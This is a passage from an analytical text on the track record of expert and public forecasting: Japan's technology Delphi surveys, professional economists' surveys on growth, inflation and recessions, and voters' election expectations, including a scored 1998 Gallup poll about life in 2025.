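Japan's surveys offer a much longer series than any of these studies. Since the fifth survey, the organisers have asked experts to assess whether the topics of earlier surveys came about. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports the assessment that accompanied the ninth survey. Twelve expert panels graded the topics of the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. They judged about 70% to be at least partially realised.

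The total depends heavily on the partial category, which includes topics realised only in part and topics realised from some points of view but not others. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives separate figures for assessments made about 20 years after each survey. The institute also sorted the topics by how soon respondents had expected them, and the last column shows the share in the short-range group.

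| Survey | Assessed | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Short-range topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with each survey, from 28% to 10%. This does not necessarily mean that the respondents became worse at forecasting, because the mix of topics also changed. Short-range topics almost disappeared from the list, and topics expected further ahead have less time to be completed within 20 years. More topics also concerned the spread of a technology into general use, which depends on social conditions and has no clear end point, so graders often chose "partially realised". But the change in the mix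 cannot explain the whole decline, because the second survey had more short-range topics than the first, yet a smaller share of its topics was fully realised.

The first survey may also have been graded on easier topics. NISTEP selected 530 of the survey's 644 topics for grading, including those that respondents had expected to be realised before 1991. If later assessments included more topics expected further in the future, the comparison favours the first survey.

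Graders also seem to have changed their minds about some topics. By the figures above, 84% of the second survey's topics were at least partially realised in 1994. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives realisation rates of 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys, which puts the second survey 16 points below the 1994 figure. Technologies rarely vanish once people use them, so unless the two assessments covered different topics, the graders must have disagreed about roughly one topic in six.

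The members of the ninth survey's panels were also grading work in their own tradition. They were experts in the same fields and were writing the next list of topics, and a high realisation rate supports the case for continuing the surveys. Sackman's objection to Martino's planned comparison, that it would check opinions against other opinions, applies here too. The next assessment had more outside checks. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes this study, which NISTEP commissioned and which covered topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. Researchers looked for published evidence that the topics graded as realised had been realised, and sent experts a questionnaire only about topics that the researchers could not settle objectively.

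### What the rate leaves out

The more basic problem is that the 2009 assessment did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo explains that it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realised. But without the years, the realisation rate hardly tests the respondents. If everyone who answered the 1971 survey had dated every topic to 1975, the graders in 2009 would still have found the same topics realised. The rate measures how well the committees chose topics, and they chose topics they already expected to happen.

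It is also unclear whether 70% is impressive, because nobody recorded in 1971 how many of the same topics an informed outsider would have picked as likely, or how many would have seemed likely from simply extending existing trends.

Some evidence suggests that the respondents' answers had predictive value. Topics they expected soon were generally realised more often than those they expected late. Unrealised topics also had lower importance ratings, averaging 61.6 on the institute's index against 65.5 for fully realised ones, though Yokoo notes that some low-rated topics in computing and communications were realised anyway. Both patterns could arise if respondents could tell hard problems from easy ones, even if their predicted dates were inaccurate.

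Topics repeated across surveys give a better idea of how accurate the dates were. In 1977 the respondents expected methods of preventing the spread of cancer through the body (metastasis) to be in practical use by 1993. The 1982 survey gave 1999 for effective measures, the 1987 survey 2002 and the 1992 survey 2007. The last three of these surveys also included the topic in a second field, where the dates were three or four years later. Between 1977 and 1992 the expected date moved 14 years later, so the goal stayed about 15 years away. Respondents to the ninth survey, in 2010, expected an effective drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

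Forecast dates for other topics slipped similarly. Respondents to the 1971 survey expected a comprehensive system of traffic control in big cities by 1983, and those in 1992 expected one by 2003. The forecast date for large, highly efficient solar cells made of amorphous silicon moved from 1998 to 2004 in consecutive surveys, and the cells were still unrealised in 2009. The ninth survey then dropped the requirement that they be made of amorphous silicon. Feedback between rounds could do little about such drift, because respondents saw one another's current answers, which all shared the same optimism.

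In the life sciences, by contrast, topics often came earlier than respondents expected. Respondents to the fifth survey expected 46 topics in that field to be realised after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the graders considered 29 of them at least partially realised. In energy and in space, where respondents also expected many topics to take a long time, only one or two came early.

The clearest case is cloning. Respondents to the first survey expected a way to reproduce laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000, and those in the sixth expected livestock to be cloned from such cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, shortly after the sixth survey's respondents had answered. Yokoo argues that using the median hid a minority who had foreseen the advance, as it had before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors.

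The early successes need the same caution as the overall rate. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that came about more than five years early, nine of them in the life sciences and medicine. The graders had marked all 13 as only partially realised. They include an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion, and a balance in the earth's heat budget achieved through cleaner energy and less waste heat. It is hard to see how the heat budget topic had been even partially realised by 2009, since the planet was still warming.

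A strict reading can also be too harsh. In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30% of the unrealised topics failed because another technology had taken their place. Respondents to the fifth survey expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. Graders marked this as unrealised, although by then the internet connected almost every country. The respondents were right that people would want such a network but wrong about how it would work. The first judgement mattered more to a planner deciding whether to invest in digital communication, and the second to a manufacturer of ISDN equipment.

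### Forecasts as maps

Organisers of Delphi surveys answer poor scores by saying that the surveys are not meant to predict a single future. Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as "mapping out possible futures", as distinct from predicting one, and claimed no reliability for their results. Kahn and Wiener likewise denied that their book was an attempt to predict. NISTEP describes the ninth survey's guiding question as "what we should do from now onward". Cuhls, who runs foresight projects at the Fraunhofer institute for innovation research in Germany, calls direct evaluation of foresight as prediction "nonsense". On this view, the purpose is to inform the government, build agreement on what to pursue and get scientists to discuss their priorities regularly.

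Part of this defence is sound. A forecast that leads a government to prevent the event, as in the panellist's example of war, has served its purpose, but a grader will mark it as a failure. A grader will also mark a forecast as a failure if research on the topic stopped because priorities changed. Governments can also make forecasts come true. Cuhls reports that in 1972 Japanese ministries, drawing on the Delphi results, signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. But if policy produced the success, the success is not evidence that the respondents could foresee the market.

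But the defence does not fit the 1964 study well. Gordon and Helmer asked for the date by which each event had an even chance of happening, and they described 1984 and 2000 in the future tense. They said only of 2100 that they were recording what people considered conceivable rather than predicting, which implies that they meant the nearer sketches as more than that. They also justified the study by arguing that even a slight improvement in reliability would benefit long-range policy, a benefit that disappears if the forecasts are not reliable enough to score.

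Deliberate choices do not explain most of the failures. Yokoo found that technical problems were the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health care they accounted for more than three quarters of the unrealised topics. The main obstacles should have been social or financial if governments had simply changed their minds. Cancer metastasis, for example, was not left unsolved by choice. A deliberate choice is a much better explanation for the abandoned Moon base, but the panel could have given one date for continued funding and another for reduced funding, as the weapons panel did for crash programmes.

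Supporters also cite the surveys' scores when they are good. Yokoo concludes that a realisation rate of nearly 70% shows the surveys to be reliable to some extent. Anyone who treats a high rate as evidence of reliability cannot dismiss a low one on the grounds that foresight is not prediction.

If these panels aim to guide policy, they should be judged by whether policy changes. Experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007 rated the effect on policy as not very high (Yoda 2012, *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*). Cuhls mentions that an evaluation of the tenth survey criticised the fact that policymakers did not know about the exercise at all. These are impressions, and participants may not see how officials use a report. But apart from the fax machine, the literature describes few decisions that clearly followed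 from a forecast.

The charts of the 1964 panels list 136 items, from telepathy to a military force on the Moon, but none describes a small computer that an ordinary person would own. The science panel did expect a central data store that many people could consult, and the automation panel expected newspapers printed at home by remote facsimile. Gordon and Helmer had warned that their method would miss unexpected breakthroughs, so this omission does not contradict them. It does make the charts less useful to planners, who need warning of surprises more than of developments they already expect.

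The rounds of a Delphi survey mainly narrow the range of dates. If readers should not rely on the dates, as this defence implies, the later rounds contribute little beyond any new reasons that panellists exchange. In Japan, realisation rates reflect how well the committees chose the topics, which they do before the first questionnaire goes out.

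## The record of economists' surveys

Much of the argument about technology panels concerns grading, because somebody has to decide whether a vaguely worded development has arrived. Surveys of economists largely avoid this problem because the answers are numbers and statistical offices publish the outcomes. The forecasts can always be compared with a crude rule such as "no change". Organisers ask the same questions every few months, in some cases for more than half a century, and economists learn within months how accurate they were, unlike the panellists of 1964.

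Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist, began the oldest of these surveys in 1946, and it still runs twice a year. The American Statistical Association started a quarterly survey in November 1968, which originally covered ten indicators for each of the next four quarters (Zarnowitz, 1972, *Forecasting Economic Conditions*). The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional arm of the US central bank, took over both in 1990. The quarterly one, now called the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, is the one researchers study most. The European Central Bank (ECB) has run an equivalent for the euro area since 1999, covering inflation, growth and unemployment.

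In the first quarter of 2026, 37 forecasters answered the US survey. The Philadelphia Fed reported that they expected the economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026, 0.7 percentage points more than the panel had expected three months earlier. Each forecaster answers once a quarter without seeing the others' current answers, so the result is close to a simple average of independent forecasts. The forecasts aren't fully independent because everybody can read the previous quarter's results.

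### Errors by horizon

In an early test, Zarnowitz (1967) calculated in *Summary Measures and Types of Error* that annual forecasts of US gross national product, the total value of the country's output, were wrong by an average of about $10 billion, or 2% of output, for 1953 to 1963. Output changed by about $22 billion in a typical year, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by about twice as much. That benchmark is easy to beat for something that grows nearly every year. Business economists did better than a forecast that the trend would continue when predicting one to three quarters ahead, but generally no better at four quarters or more.

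Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, made the comparison more carefully for 1985 to 2007. One benchmark repeats the latest known figure, and another is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. Stark estimated the formulas only on data available to the forecasters at the time. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. The last two columns divide it by the benchmark's error, so a figure below 1 means the panel did better.

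| Variable | Quarter forecast | Typical error | Compared with no change | Compared with autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Current | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Output growth | Four ahead | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Inflation | Current | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Inflation | Four ahead | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment rate | Current | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Unemployment rate | Four ahead | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
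| Ten-year interest rate (from 1993) | Current | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Ten-year interest rate (from 1993) | Four ahead | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

For output growth, "no change" is a weak benchmark, because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that the last rate is a poor guide to the next. The autoregression is a fairer test, and the panel was only 1 or 2% better than it when forecasting two or more quarters ahead. At that range the autoregression predicts roughly the average growth rate of recent years, so the panel did little better than assuming the economy would grow at its usual rate. If the panel's errors follow a bell curve, a forecast of 2.5% growth four quarters ahead has an 80% range from about 0.2% to 4.8%.

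Inflation moves more slowly, and four quarters ahead the hard benchmark to beat was a forecast of no change. The panel's small lead over it could easily be due to chance. Elaborate models do not generally do better, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) repeats an established finding that survey forecasts of inflation often beat them. Privileged access does not help much either. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, found that before the pandemic private forecasts of consumer prices were on average about as good as those of the central bank's staff.

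The panel did best on unemployment, although part of its lead came from fresher data, since forecasters usually know the first month's rate when they answer. Once Stark gave the formula the same monthly figures, the panel's advantage for the current quarter shrank from 40% to 15%, but four quarters ahead it was still about 20%. For long-term interest rates, the panel had no advantage over a forecast of no change beyond the next quarter or so, as one would expect given that bond prices already reflect most of what forecasters know.

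The measured accuracy of these surveys depends on which output figures are used, because statisticians revise them for years. The typical error for current-quarter growth was 1.40 points against the first published figures and 1.92 against the figures as they stood in 2010. The panel's lead over the autoregression was 19% on the first figures and 9% on the 2010 ones.

### Why the plain average is hard to beat

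Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how the average forecast improves as the US panel grows, and found that most of the gain came from the first five to ten forecasters. The formula for shared error, which assumes that every pair of forecasters has equally correlated errors, fitted the data almost perfectly. The gains were greater for inflation than for growth, which implies that forecasters' errors about growth are more correlated.

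The choice between the mean and the median of economists' forecasts hardly affects accuracy. The Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021) generally found no significant difference between the two, and in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) the median was closer to the outcome than the mean in 50.4% of cases.

In 2013 Véronique Genre and three colleagues tried many weighting schemes on the ECB's survey. Few beat the equal-weighted average for growth and unemployment, though the schemes had more success with inflation. Economists call the general difficulty of beating equal weights the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy ought to do better, since equal weights are only one of the possible choices. *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts* (2025), which tested a machine-learning method on the US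 survey, still describes the plain mean as a challenging benchmark.

Part of the explanation is that past scores are noisy. A panellist who answers every quarterly survey for ten years makes 40 forecasts of the year ahead, but neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same months, so they amount to about ten separate tests. Few panellists have even that many, because participation is voluntary and the panel changes from quarter to quarter, as *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) points out.

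Forecasters' skill also depends on conditions. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that the ECB's panellists differed in accuracy, but some were relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If an organiser estimates weights from a calm decade, they will therefore favour the forecasters who do better in calm periods, even when a crisis begins.

One can also correct the forecasters' average instead of reweighting them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites studies that found that individual forecasters tend to overreact to news while their average underreacts. Both can happen if forecasters see different news. Suppose three pieces of bad news each justify cutting a growth forecast by 1 point, and each of three forecasters sees only one of them. If all three overreact and cut by 1.5 points, the average also falls by 1.5 points, although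 the news as a whole justified 3. Pushing the average further in the direction it has just moved would help here, for the same reason that extremising helps with probabilities.

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, used a machine-learning algorithm to look for correctable errors in survey forecasts, and concluded that even professionals give their own judgement too much weight relative to public data. But a correction works only while the pattern behind it lasts. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, describes a statistical model that forecast next-quarter unemployment with 33% less error than an autoregression between 2007 and 2019. After the pandemic, the simple relationships behind much of that gain made its forecasts worse. Some of the model's inputs signalled a recession after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but none came.

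### Missed recessions

The United States has had only eight recessions since 1968, too few to judge how well anyone forecasts them. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts a recession whenever output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 cases, or 12% of the total. The forecasts are monthly averages of private economists' predictions, published by the firm Consensus Economics.

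| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasters rarely predicted a recession a year ahead, but their few predictions were somewhat informative. Of the 13 recessions they predicted in April of the year before, 5 occurred (38%), about three times the usual rate of recessions. According to a VoxEU column, the results are similar for forecasts made at shorter notice and for recessions defined by quarterly data.

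The problem is an old one. At the end of 1953, American forecasters correctly expected output to be lower in 1954, but the downturn had already begun, around July 1953. Zarnowitz concluded that they had recognised the turn fairly promptly rather than predicted it.

Some of the misses occur because surveys ask for a single figure. Suppose a forecaster thinks that output will fall by 2% if there is a recession and grow by 3% if there isn't. The probability-weighted average is negative only when the chance of recession exceeds 60%. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance, more than three times the normal risk, will still publish a growth forecast of 1%, and An and colleagues will count a miss if the recession comes. This doesn't excuse the earliest forecasts. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3%, close to the figure for all years, so the panels had barely noticed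 any extra risk.

An and colleagues suggest several explanations without choosing firmly among them. The simplest is that the available data don't contain the information needed to predict a downturn. Forecasters work from the same official statistics, which arrive late, and use similar methods. The ECB's panellists mostly combine judgement with simple statistical models, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). Averaging more people's forecasts won't reveal a downturn if nothing in their shared data points to one.

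Incentives may also keep forecasts close together, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession stands out more than one who misses a recession that most others also missed. Giampiero Gallo, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon found in 2002 that the forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics moved towards the previous month's published average and could converge on the wrong figure. The published average thus works like the feedback in a Delphi survey, but without the reasons behind the forecasts.

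Forecasters may also be slow to accept news. If they used all their information at once, one revision would not help to predict the next. But when the average forecast fell by 1 point between October and April, it typically fell by another third of a point by the following October. An and colleagues could not detect this pattern in recession years, when forecasters revised quickly but started too late. Slowness to accept news therefore explains sluggish forecasts in ordinary years better than it explains missed recessions.

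The evidence on incentives is also mixed. The International Monetary Fund is an official lender whose staff do not compete for clients, yet it missed 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before, and private forecasters missed 148. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which fear of raising a false alarm about a recession does not explain. Even in December of a boom year, their average growth forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Missing information probably explains most of the failure, while herding makes the forecasts look more certain than they should.

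### The inflation surge

The panel's next large error was on inflation. In May 2021, as the American economy reopened, the panel raised its growth forecast for the year from 4.5% to 6.3% (the Philadelphia Fed's *Faster Pace of Economic Rebound with Stronger Labor Markets* (2021)). But its median forecast for 2021 core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.3%, according to Financial Advisor's *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming*. The actual rate was about 4.5%. Late that year, the panel forecast 2.3% for 2022, and the actual rate was 4.7%.

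The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) found that the panel's average absolute error in forecasting core inflation one year ahead rose from 0.34 percentage points in 2011–19 to 1.54 in 2020–23. The error of the central bank's policymakers, who had slightly later information, rose from 0.28 to 1.39. Their forecasts and the private ones moved together almost throughout, another case of shared error. Households did slightly better than professionals in 2020–23, but had done clearly worse before.

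The Chicago Fed cautions that a well-founded forecast can fail because of an unforeseeable event, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The invasion may explain part of the error for 2022, but none of the error for 2021.

*Deep-π* (October 2026) compares twelve of the panel's quarterly forecasts, from 2021 to 2023, with a neural network's estimates. The network was much closer to the outcome while inflation was rising, but the forecasters anticipated the fall better. They may deserve only limited credit for that, because they had kept predicting a return towards the central bank's 2% target, which was wrong in 2021 and became right later. The network also had an advantage, because its designers knew about the surge when they built it, even though they gave it only the data available at each date.

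### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

It is tempting to read a panel's interquartile range as its margin of error. The US survey lets researchers check, because it also asks for probabilities. Croushore (1993) describes the questions, in which each forecaster states the chances that growth and inflation will fall into particular ranges. Averaging these answers gives a probability distribution for the whole panel, whose variance has two parts:

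variance of the panel's distribution = average variance of the individual distributions + variance of the individual central forecasts

Disagreement between forecasters is only part of a panel's uncertainty, because each forecaster is also uncertain about their own forecast. Suppose three people forecast inflation of 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.6%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variance of their central forecasts is 0.06 and the average individual variance is 1, so the total variance is 1.06 and disagreement accounts for about 6% of it.

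Disagreement is still a useful warning, since *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that a wide spread of answers in the US survey goes with a poor group forecast. But Doelp's *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) found that high disagreement is a bad reason to replace the panel with a formula. It compared the panel with a simple autoregression from 1985 to 2017, measuring disagreement by the interquartile range of the previous quarter's survey. Of 144 tests, covering nine variables at several horizons, 56 showed that the panel's relative accuracy depended significantly on disagreement, and in all 56 the panel gained on the formula as disagreement rose. Disagreement rises sharply in recessions, when the panel does badly but a formula that extends the recent past probably does worse.

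Forecasters can also be too sure of themselves. In May 2021 the panel gave core inflation a 0.5% chance of exceeding 4% that year. If its distribution was a bell curve centred on 2.3%, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. The actual rate of 4.5% was then more than three standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of a rate at least that high was roughly 1 in 2,300. One such miss could be bad luck, but Michael Clements reported in 2014 that, across many rounds of the US survey, forecasters tend to be overconfident a year or more ahead and underconfident at short horizons. This would be expected if they state much the same margin of error at every horizon.

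Forecasters' stated margins of error might still be useful if they widened when errors were about to grow. Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, asked whether they do (Del Negro 2024). Earlier research by Del Negro, Federico Bassetti and Roberto Casarin had found that larger stated uncertainty goes with larger errors at short horizons. For output growth nearly two years ahead, they found no relationship, either across forecasters or over time.

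## The record of public opinion

Unlike the economists who answer surveys, members of the public don't forecast for a living, and pollsters seldom ask them to make forecasts. Pollsters usually ask what people want or intend, such as whom they would vote for or whether they plan to buy a car. They then turn the answers into a forecast by assuming that people will do what they say and that the sample resembles the population.

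People are not very good at predicting even their own behaviour. *Vote Self-Prediction* compared people's answers in seven pre-election surveys with whether they later voted. Many who said they would vote did not, and many others voted after saying they wouldn't. It also notes that only two of the 31 national polls published in the week before the 2012 US presidential election came within two percentage points of the result.

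Pollsters can ask people to predict an outcome, such as who will win an election, instead of asking whom they will vote for.

### Voting intentions and voting expectations

Voters asked who will win an election can draw on their own voting intentions and on what they know about how their friends, relatives and colleagues will vote. They may also know how firm those people's intentions are.

Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate. On average, 55% of the people in a poll will say they intend to vote for that candidate. Suppose each person in the poll also thinks of 11 voters, themselves and ten others picked at random, and names the candidate whom most of the 11 support. About 63% will name the candidate who is ahead. A poll of 38 people will then pick the winner about 96% of the time if it goes by whom the majority expects to win, but only about 73% of the time if it goes by how the majority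 intends to vote.

*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares voters' expectations with their voting intentions as forecasts. It uses the American National Election Studies, academic surveys that asked the same people, about a month before presidential elections, whom they intended to vote for and whom they expected to carry their state. The data cover 345 state contests between 1952 and 2008, with an average of 38 respondents each. The candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 279 contests (81%), while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 239 (69%). The majority answers differed in 76 contests, and the expected winner won 58 of them.

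The gain is smaller than in the example, partly because real respondents' friends are not a random sample of voters. It is largest in small polls, because a poll of thousands already gives a good measure of intentions and the respondents' knowledge of their friends adds less.

To forecast vote shares, Rothschild and Wolfers had to convert the percentage of people who expect a candidate to win into a percentage of the vote. They assumed that each respondent has a noisy impression of the final vote share, and names the candidate if that impression is above one half. If *x* is the proportion expecting the candidate to win, the forecast vote share is

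*v* = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(*x*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If two thirds of people expect a candidate to win, the forecast is 56.5% of the vote. The figure of 0.15, which they estimated from the surveys, is the typical error of one person's impression, and a random sample of about 11 voters would have the same error. Since friends tend to vote alike, they calculated that a respondent would need to know the intentions of about 20 people to be that well informed.

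They also corrected both kinds of forecast for small samples and for the surveys' lean towards the Democrats. The expectation forecasts then missed the vote share by 4.2 points on average, and the intention forecasts by 5.6. The best weighted average of the two gave expectations about 90% of the weight. For 2008, which they had left out of the estimation, expectations again had the smaller error (5.6 points against 6.3), but with only 34 states the difference could easily be due to chance.

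Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries that had included both questions. In the last 90 days before an election, expectations picked the winner in 83% of these polls and intentions in 76%. More than 180 days before, expectations did worse, at 48% against 63%. Both gaps are largely due to a few Australian elections. Without the Australian polls, expectations led by 83% to 80% in the last 90 days and by 65% to 60% more than 180 days before. This collection is only weak evidence that expectations predict better than intentions, and it gives little reason to think that they do worse at longer range.

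The longest record of surveys asking people who they expect to win comes from American presidential elections. Graefe (2014), in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*, found that the majority named the winner in 193 of 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012, or 89%. Those surveys cover only 21 elections, so they amount to far fewer than 217 independent tests. Graefe also compared expectation surveys with four other methods over the last 100 days before each of the seven elections from 1988 to 2012. According to *Expectations*, a page from PollyVote, the election-forecasting project that Graefe works on, the surveys' error in predicting vote share was 51% lower than that of polls of voting intentions and 6% lower than that of prediction markets. They also beat expert judgement and statistical models. The lead over polls is large, but a 6% lead over markets in seven elections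 is weak evidence that expectation surveys are more accurate than markets.

Expectation surveys can be used alongside other forecasting methods. PollyVote averages forecasts from polls, markets, experts and models, and Graefe found in *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys to a combined forecast* that this average would have been more accurate than expectation surveys between 1992 and 2012, even without including them. For Britain, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck compared one forecasting model that used expectations with seven that used intentions in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, which covers 449 months of polls from 1950 to 2017. The expectations model was also more accurate there.

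### Close elections

PollyVote has updated Graefe's formula for American elections with data from 2016 and 2020. If *E* is the proportion of people who expect the incumbent party's candidate to win, the forecast share of the two-party vote, in per cent, is

*V* = 41.4 + 15.9 × *E*

The line relating expectations to vote share is fairly flat, so the forecast cannot exceed 57.3%. In 1964, 91% of respondents expected Lyndon Johnson to win, which gives a forecast of 55.9% of the vote, and he received 61.3%. Landslides like that are rare, and in ordinary elections a flat line helps because even a large mistake about who will win changes the forecast vote share only a little.

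In a race as close as the 2024 election, a method with an excellent record on vote shares can still be little better than chance at picking the winner. Kamala Harris, the incumbent party's candidate, received about 49.2% of the two-party vote and lost to Donald Trump. The formula gives that share if 49% of people expected her to win. If 59% had, it would have given 50.8%, which is the wrong winner but an error of only 1.6 points.

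The formula forecasts the popular vote, while people are asked who will win the election. In 2016 most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to win. She won the popular vote but lost the Electoral College to Trump, so the public's forecast counts as correct if it is scored on the popular vote.

### Hoping and expecting

People tend to expect the result they want. Before the 1932 presidential election, Samuel Hayes found that 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected their candidate to win. Roosevelt won easily. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) lists similar results from many elections and sports. In one study of more than 1,000 football supporters, 93% predicted that their team would win the match.

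In 1938 the psychologists Hadley Cantril and Douglas McGregor separately published studies of how people predict social and political events. Both concluded that wishes influence predictions most when the situation is ambiguous. Where the evidence was clear, people with opposite attitudes made much the same prediction. McGregor added that the matter also had to be important to the person. People did predict unwelcome events too, such as war. In April 1938 Science News ran the headline "World War, Downfall of Nazis Predicted in Princeton Poll". The poll was probably Cantril's, since he taught at Princeton. Both predictions came true within seven years.

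It is harder to show that hopes cause expectations. As Krizan and Windschitl point out, someone who knows a candidate's strengths may both like the candidate and expect a win, and some people come to support whoever seems likely to win. They also suggest that wishful thinking might be weaker in forecasts than in other judgements, because forecasters know they will find out whether they were right and may be less optimistic for fear of being wrong or disappointed.

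Rothschild and Wolfers showed that some of the link between whom people support and whom they expect to win would appear even without wishful thinking. Suppose each voter in a tied race judges it from their own vote and those of ten random friends. Their candidate has a majority of the 11 if at least five of the friends agree with them, and the chance of that is 62%. So 62% of voters who reasonably judge the race this way would expect their own side to win.

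In the surveys, 71% of voters expected the candidate they intended to vote for to carry their state. Among people who intended to vote Democrat, 69% expected the Democrat to win the state, against 27% of those who intended to vote Republican, a gap of 42 points. Rothschild and Wolfers say that their full model, which also allows for friends who vote alike and for news that everyone sees, explains about half of the gap. That seems too high, because for a close race the model implies that 57.6% of each side expects to win, a gap of 15 points, or a little over a third of the actual one. The rest may come from wishful thinking or from voters underestimating how unrepresentative their friends are.

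Football gives a cleaner test because fans with different allegiances can predict the same match. *Hope Over Experience* describes a study that collected predictions from National Football League fans in every week of the 2008 season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams all season, and their bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

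### Balanced and lopsided samples

The errors that partisan hopes introduce into a forecast partly cancel out, because supporters of the two sides err in opposite directions. How far they cancel depends on the mix of voters in the sample. By the percentages above, 48% of a sample with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican voters would expect a Democratic win. For the same contest, that share would be 60% with four Democrats for every Republican and 35% with four Republicans for every Democrat.

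A lopsided sample is still usable if the organisers know which way it leans and by how much. Rothschild and Wolfers tested an extreme case, forecasting from one party's voters only. The share of Democrats who expected a Democratic win was 20 points higher than the actual vote implied, and the share of Republicans who did was 11 points lower. For everybody together, the error was only 4 points. After they subtracted the usual bias, forecasts from Democrats alone missed the vote share by 5.0 points on average and those from Republicans alone by 4.8, compared with about 5.5 for forecasts from everybody's voting intentions.

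Correcting for the bias requires a series of past elections from which to estimate it, and the bias must stay the same. No such series exists for a cause that comes to a vote only once. In 2010, supporters of a proposal to legalise recreational marijuana in California had high expectations that it would pass, but it failed, according to an Iowa State University (2013) article on Krizan's work. Hopes that nearly everyone shares pose a different problem, because no sample can be balanced so that they cancel out.

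### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

Answers to questions about the distant future include many hopes of that kind. In 1998 the polling company Gallup and the newspaper *USA Today* telephoned 1,055 Americans and asked what life would be like in 2025. *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, Gallup's own retrospective by Evans and Saad, lists the percentages but does not score the individual items. The table scores the twelve whose outcomes are reasonably clear.

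| Development by 2025 | Expected it | What happened | Majority right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease | 76% | Covid-19 spread worldwide in 2020 | Yes |
| A Black president | 69% | Barack Obama, elected in 2008 | Yes |
| A woman president | 66% | None | No |
| People routinely living to 100 | 61% | Life expectancy of about 79 | No |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | Effective treatment, but no general cure | No |
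| A cure for cancer | 59% | No general cure | No |
| Online shopping replaces shops | 56% | About a sixth of retail sales | No |
| A nuclear strike | 48% | None | Yes |
| Mass transport largely replaces cars | 38% | It did not | Yes |
| Most people self-employed | 34% | About one worker in ten | Yes |
| Space travel for ordinary people | 29% | A few wealthy or sponsored passengers | Yes |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | None | Yes |

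The majority was right on seven of the twelve. Someone who had answered "no" every time would have been right on ten. Treating the percentages as probabilities gives the public a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, while always answering "no" scores 0.17. This comparison is rough, because 59% of people expecting a cure for cancer is not the same as a 59% chance of one. Respondents answered only yes or no, so they did not have to express tiny probabilities, but their answers do not show how sure they were. The list is also short, and Gallup chose the questions.

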